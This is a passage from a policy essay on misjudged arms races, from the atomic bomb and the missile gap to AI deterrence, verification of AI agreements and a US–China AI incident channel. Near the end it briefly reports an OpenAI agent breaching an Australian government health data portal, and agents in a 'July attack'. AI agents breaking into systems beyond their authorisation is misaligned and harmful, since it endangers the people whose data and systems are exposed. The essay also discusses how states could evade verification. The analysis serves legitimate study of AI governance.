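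The bomb also had other purposes. In May 1943 a committee of senior officials discussed where to use the first one and favoured a Japanese fleet in the Pacific, partly because the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode. Makhijani thinks this suggests that Japan was the likely target from early on, though he admits that the evidence is fragmentary. The discussion was also partly speculative, as the war was far from over. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

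This fits the models poorly. In them, a team cuts corners only to beat its rival, so a leader that found it had no competitor should have stopped cutting corners entirely. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and although calculations showed this to be very unlikely, he and others remained uneasy until the first test. By July 1945 the Americans could have taken months to check again without any danger from Germany. But they were still at war with Japan, and a delay would have been harmful for reasons unrelated to losing a race.

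Accurate knowledge might have done more to slow the bomb project before it had factories and a budget to defend. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to look into the bomb in 1939, said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." But he said this after Hiroshima, and he did not make the decision to build it. In March 1942 Roosevelt's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, told him that the bomb might decide the war and that it would be very serious if the enemy got it first. Proof that Germany had given up would have removed only the second reason for building it.

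### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site summarising an article in *Foreign Policy*, the US Air Force predicted that the Soviets would have 500 by 1960, based on what their factories could produce. The Air Force assumed that the Soviets would build as many missiles as they could, but they had chosen not to build the hundreds they were capable of.

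In 1961, photographs from new spy satellites helped the United States discover that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental ballistic missiles. The United States had about 40 of its own. By 1965, the American total had passed 1,000, according to figures that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite.

They use the missile race to illustrate the danger of private information. In their account, the Americans thought they were behind and took risks to catch up, so the Soviets might have prevented the race by credibly revealing how few missiles they had. The dates fit this account poorly, because American officials learned the true number in 1961 and most of the 1,000 missiles came afterwards. The United States was also ahead, so it resembles the leader in the table above that underestimates its lead, except that it kept racing after it discovered its mistake.

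Secrecy explains some of this. The 1961 estimate was classified above top secret, and for years Air Force forecasts had received more attention than lower ones from the Army and Navy. But in October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States was well ahead, so the public could have known too. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960, which made it awkward to treat the new figures as a reason to build less.

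The figures also showed only how many missiles the Soviets had in 1961, while planners had to think years ahead, because a missile ordered that year might have to deter whatever the Soviets had in 1965. Satellites had corrected the American picture of Soviet capability, but not of Soviet intentions. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

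Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the threat at the RAND Corporation, thought the number was evidence about intentions. The years from 1959 to 1962 were the only time when the Soviets could have built enough missiles to disarm the United States in a surprise attack, and they had not built them. This made him doubt that they were bent on conquest. His inference was reasonable, but an official who thought American strength had restrained the Soviets could take the same four missiles as a reason to stay strong. Jervis's two models, of the frightened rival and the ambitious one, allow for either reading.

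Correcting the error may even have sped up the Soviet buildup. Moscow learned from Gilpatric's speech that its bluff had failed and the Americans knew how weak it was. The Soviet test of the largest bomb in history nine days later can't simply have been a reply, since it must have taken longer than that to prepare. But a government whose rival has just discovered its weakness has a good reason to catch up, and the Soviet missile force grew rapidly from the mid-1960s.

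### What Belfield and others conclude about AI

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, warned in 2022 that well-meaning people could make the same mistake about artificial general intelligence. They might believe in an "AGI gap" and support a crash programme against a rival that was not running one. His three lessons were to make sure that the race is real, to be wary when officials insist on secrecy, and to remember that governments can't run such a programme without the scientists. Belfield and Ruhl made the case to a wider audience in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, borrowing the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that doesn't suit a state's real circumstances.

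The *Foreign Policy* article that Minval summarised views China's aims much as Chan does, and adds that Washington may therefore be measuring the wrong thing this time. If so, better measurements of Chinese models would not correct the error, just as a better count of Soviet factories would not have revealed how many missiles Moscow wanted.

Belfield's first lesson is sound but limited, because his examples are all races that one side imagined or exaggerated. American officials also underestimated the Soviets, who built an atomic bomb much sooner than expected and ran a germ-weapons programme that the officials largely missed. A government that always doubted claims of a race would have been right about the German atomic bomb but would have failed to recognise the Soviet work on germ weapons. Belfield thinks the atomic scientists were arguably right to start work, given what they knew at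 the time.

Timing matters more than Belfield's lessons suggest. Information about Germany and the Soviet Union arrived after the Americans had built factories, placed orders and made public promises, and by then it changed very little. For AI, many similar commitments are already in place. Belfield defined a crash programme as one that costs 0.4% of America's yearly output, the Manhattan Project's peak share, or about $84 billion a year. The four largest American data-centre companies planned to spend nearly eight times that in 2026 without any government programme.

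Companies are spending most of that money hoping to profit from customers, and China is only one of the reasons they give. If the US government learned that Beijing had no plan to build superintelligence, it would have one less argument for looser rules, and some people might feel freer to slow down. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with one another, and each knows the others are trying to build it.

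## How a restrained rival could prove its restraint

A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing may go further than racing in return and attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Under such a scheme, a state that was holding back would badly need a way to prove it.

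### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. His co-authors, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, had both urged Washington to compete harder with China. The three call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the rival's data centres. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, the scheme threatens action before the rival succeeds.

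The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such projects are vulnerable for now because the data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt.

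The scheme works only if each state can recognise a real bid. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Suppose the analysts had thought a secret Chinese bid 5% likely, and would expect such a stockpile 80% of the time with a bid and 30% of the time without one. Their estimate rises to 12%, so an attack would have an 88% chance of hitting an innocent project. Officials who think missing a real bid would be nine times as harmful as a needless attack would still attack, because their threshold for acting is 10%.

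Each side can also realize that the other may be reasoning this way, which gives both a motive to strike first. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to plant evidence that it is further behind than it is. If its rival discovers the deception, the state's honest signs of restraint will look planted too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence rather than from their proposal. They argue that poor information would tempt states to attack in any case, and that agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines and inspections would reduce the risk. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to check.

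They are right that a government afraid of permanent subjection might attack without any doctrine. But they also want sabotage to become more accepted, which would make it easier to order an attack on mistaken evidence. They write that a rival would give "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions by protecting its projects and dismissing negotiations. But a state that was merely frightened would protect its data centres too, especially if it knew its rivals might bomb them.

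That protection could also make the scheme more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, objects that the red lines are unclear, that nobody can monitor them, and that the threats may not be credible.

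### Why reassurance is harder than showing resolve

A determined state can prove its resolve by accepting a loss that a bluffer would find too great, because the determined state has more to gain from being believed. When a state tries to reassure its rival, however, an aggressor often has more to gain from being believed than a restrained state does. The invented values below follow the structure of a model by Patell and Guest, in which one state is about to acquire overwhelming power and its rival must decide whether to attack first.

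| Outcome | Value to a restrained state | Value to an aggressive state |
|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks now | −4 | −4 |
| The rival holds off, and the state leaves it alone | 0 | 0 |
| The rival holds off, and the state later crushes it | 0 | 6 |

A restrained state avoids a loss of 4 if its rival trusts it. An aggressive state avoids the same loss and also gains 6, so trust is worth 10 to it. Suppose either state could win the rival's trust by spending money it will never get back. Both would spend 3, so the rival would learn nothing from that. Only the aggressive state would spend 5, because the restrained one would lose less by fighting, so spending that much would be evidence of aggression.

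A gesture that requires the same sacrifice from a restrained state and an aggressive one can distinguish them only if the restrained state values being trusted more. It might want decades of trade that an aggressor doesn't care about. If trust was worth 8 to a restrained state and 5 to an aggressive one, only the restrained state would gain from a gesture that required a sacrifice of 6.

A penalty for breaking a promise works better, because a state that keeps its word never incurs it. With a penalty of 7, an aggressive state that crushed its rival would end up with −1 and would do better to leave the rival alone. Aggressive and restrained states would both make the promise, so it would not reveal which kind the rival was facing, but the rival would no longer need to know. The promise could reveal the difference only if the penalty were at least 10 and the aggressor preferred an immediate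 war to holding an advantage it could not use.

The American political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out much of the general theory in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He looked for gestures risky enough that a state planning to exploit its rival would not make them, but not so risky that a trustworthy state would refuse. He used the end of the Cold War as an example. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have lost far more from that cut than one with no such plan. Even so, American intelligence analysts remained unconvinced for months.

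A government has fewer ways to prove its restraint with AI than with conventional weapons. Satellites can watch a tank division leave, and replacing it takes years, but a government that deletes a dangerous AI model in front of witnesses may have kept a copy.

### Patell and Guest's options for the United States

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They take the four kinds of cost that Quek tested as signals of resolve and apply them to restraint.

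| Kind of cost | How it might show restraint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | Voters may not punish a leader who breaks it to the country's benefit |
| Sunk | Money spent now that the state can't recover | An aggressor would pay it too |
| Installment | Research paid for every year on AI that respects sovereignty | An aggressor would pay it too |
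| Reducible | Assets that the state forfeits if it attacks | They must be worth more than what it could gain by attacking |

When a state breaks its word, foreign governments usually punish it by refusing to deal with it later, but a state that dominated all the others would have little reason to mind. Patell and Guest therefore see more promise in reducible costs, such as a deposit held by a third party. If the deposit had a repayment date, however, an aggressor could wait for its money and then attack. They suggest that the United States could instead keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. An American government strong enough to crush a major power might also be able to retake the chips by force, but it would have to strike both places at once.

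All these signals have what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A signal has to show how the United States would behave after AI had made it far more powerful, but a sacrifice that seems large now might be trivial by then. A deposit worth 1% of the country's yearly output today would be worth only 0.1% of it if AI made the economy ten times as large.

The type-shift problem is that intentions change. A new president may have different aims, and the present one may come to want domination once it becomes possible. In the model, the rival attacks first if the chance of such a change, multiplied by the harm of being crushed, exceeds the harm of war. If war would do the rival 4 units of harm and being crushed would do it 20, it attacks when it thinks the chance is above 20%. This assumes that the penalty for breaking a promise would not restrain the new leaders. A large enough penalty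 would, so the type-shift problem most undermines promises with weak penalties.

Another approach is to make an attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that can't design overwhelming weapons, or that refuse to. Neither is easy. Developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and anyone who holds a model's weights can easily remove them. An AI system that is useful for ordinary science may also help to invent weapons, and a harmless system could help to build a dangerous successor.

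The guarantee could also apply to the weapons. An "active shield" would fire only after an enemy had attacked, so its owner could not use it to strike first. But someone would have to decide what sensor readings count as an attack. The owner would have a motive to fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and the enemy would have a motive to hide a real one. The test would be simpler for a weapon that switched itself off over another country's territory, because it would depend only on the weapon's location.

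Patell and Guest also describe steps that need no new technology. The government could require AI developers to write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes, and give Congress more say over the use of force. Laws on the use of force would need to be worded to cover AI weapons. A bill Congress considered in 2014 applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI weapons might meet neither condition. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were coming. Beijing could make less use of measures that depend on Congress or voters, and the paper leaves open how other countries could adapt its ideas.

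Patell and Guest conclude that it would be difficult to reassure adversaries who were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it to crush them. It might still be feasible with a great deal of political effort and some technical breakthroughs. They think adversaries are more likely to be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it that way. Suppose a rival gives each a 60% chance, assuming the ones before it. The chance of being crushed is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, slightly above the example's 20% threshold. If modest measures lowered only the last figure to 50%, the total would fall to 18% and the rival would hold off.

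This is the most hopeful part of the argument, because imperfect signals could be enough and the measures would need to last only until the rival caught up or the two sides reached a settlement. But the doubts that make reassurance easier could fade as AI improves. A signal that was enough in 2026 might be far too weak once both governments thought a decisive advantage was close.

### What inspectors could and could not see

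Most of these promises would be worth little unless a rival could check them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden data centres or training runs. Some can be used without the suspected country's permission, while others require it to admit inspectors or chip manufacturers to build special features into their chips.

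| Method | What it can show | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips through customs records | Unusual imports of advanced chips | Make chips at home or use older ones |
| Monitoring power | A data centre's size and roughly how much computing it can do | Disguise the demand, or put the data centre inside a power station |
| Satellite and infrared images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water |
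| Inspecting data centres | How many chips there are and, if they keep logs, what they have done | Do the forbidden work at another site |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and what they are for | Keep the staff small and cut off from outsiders |

Power readings are one example of how much these methods can miss. A site with 100,000 chips might draw 140 megawatts, at an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip. If each chip ran at the rate implied by DeepSeek's figures for V3, the site could do about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. An inspector whose estimate was 10% too low could therefore miss about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations that month, enough to train V3 two and a half times. Wasil and colleagues give about 10²⁵ operations as the amount used to train the most powerful models of 2024.

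Using several methods together should help. If each of the five methods missed a hidden site half the time, independently of the others, all five would miss it about 3% of the time. But a state hiding a site can defeat several methods with one plan. For example, a data centre inside a power station, filled with domestically made chips, would escape both the power monitors and the customs records.

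It is harder still to prove that something does not exist. Patell and Guest note that an adversary would have to be sure both that the AI systems it knew about were harmless and that there were no others. Iraq had the same difficulty proving that it had no germ weapons after it secretly destroyed them.

These methods also reveal capability better than intention. Chips draw about the same power whatever job they do, so their power use reveals little about their purpose. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is stronger. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but no chip count could confirm this. Better algorithms can also get more capability from a known stock of chips, which surprised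 many people about DeepSeek.

Whistleblowers are the best source on what a project is for, but also the easiest to fake. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding them, and cite an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10–30% of the penalties collected. Three people who reported on Merrill Lynch received a total of $83 million. Rewards on that scale would encourage honest insiders to come forward, but they would also attract fabricators like Curveball, and a rival could send a source it controls to collect the money.

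An inspector who checks what AI model a data centre is training may also learn how to train it, so a restrained country might refuse inspection for the same commercial and military reasons as one that is racing. The Open Skies Treaty offers a partial precedent. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe how it let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed quality. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft first, or supply its own. Bucknall and colleagues think that research on verifying AI agreements would suit cooperation between the United States and China. The Americans and Soviets also worked together during the Cold War to test methods for verifying limits on nuclear weapons.

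### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The arrangement Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 is much less ambitious than any of this. Their trade negotiators had already discussed AI that month, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House described a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a separate channel for incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what the two sides would tell each other.

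On 11 November 2026, the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). The two countries were still establishing the channel. Public reports do not show whether officials held the exchange due by November.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, thinks both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. They would probably also need technical staff to do this. He thinks one likely reason for notification would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Australia has already described a cross-border case, saying that one of OpenAI's agents breached a government health data portal. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants both leaders to be told quickly about any incident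 that affects the control of nuclear weapons.

A message through the channel would prove little at first, because a government could call any attack an accident. But if the two governments used it often, they could build the kind of reputation for honesty that Fearon allowed for. Reporting an embarrassing incident before the other side noticed it would be better evidence of good faith than denying one already in the news. Xiao recommends starting small for similar reasons. She suggests that the two countries compare their safety tests, rehearse their responses to an AI system's failure, and agree on what their terms mean. These steps would not show whether either country was trying to build superintelligence, but they could make both less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

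### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone who works inside an AI company can learn more about its intentions than an inspector who measures its electricity use. In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to this whether or not others did, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised that his company would match that commitment.

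By the end of September, two companies had made a promise, but a promise is not evidence of what they are building. Its value will depend on whether the evaluators can see unreleased models and internal plans and can publish findings the company dislikes. A company that could choose what the evaluators saw could use them much as the KGB used a false volunteer. With real access, evaluators could learn things they could not learn by counting chips, as METR did when it examined what the agents in the July attack had been trying to do.

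American companies have the most to gain from outside evaluators. Anthropic's safety policy calls for clear evidence about every competitor, and evaluators could supply some of it without revealing trade secrets. Evaluators would do less to reassure Beijing. Chinese officials who see American AI companies as part of a hostile state would probably see the evaluators the same way, unless China had some say in choosing them. Even an evaluator trusted by both governments could report only what a company planned to build, not what Washington would do with it.
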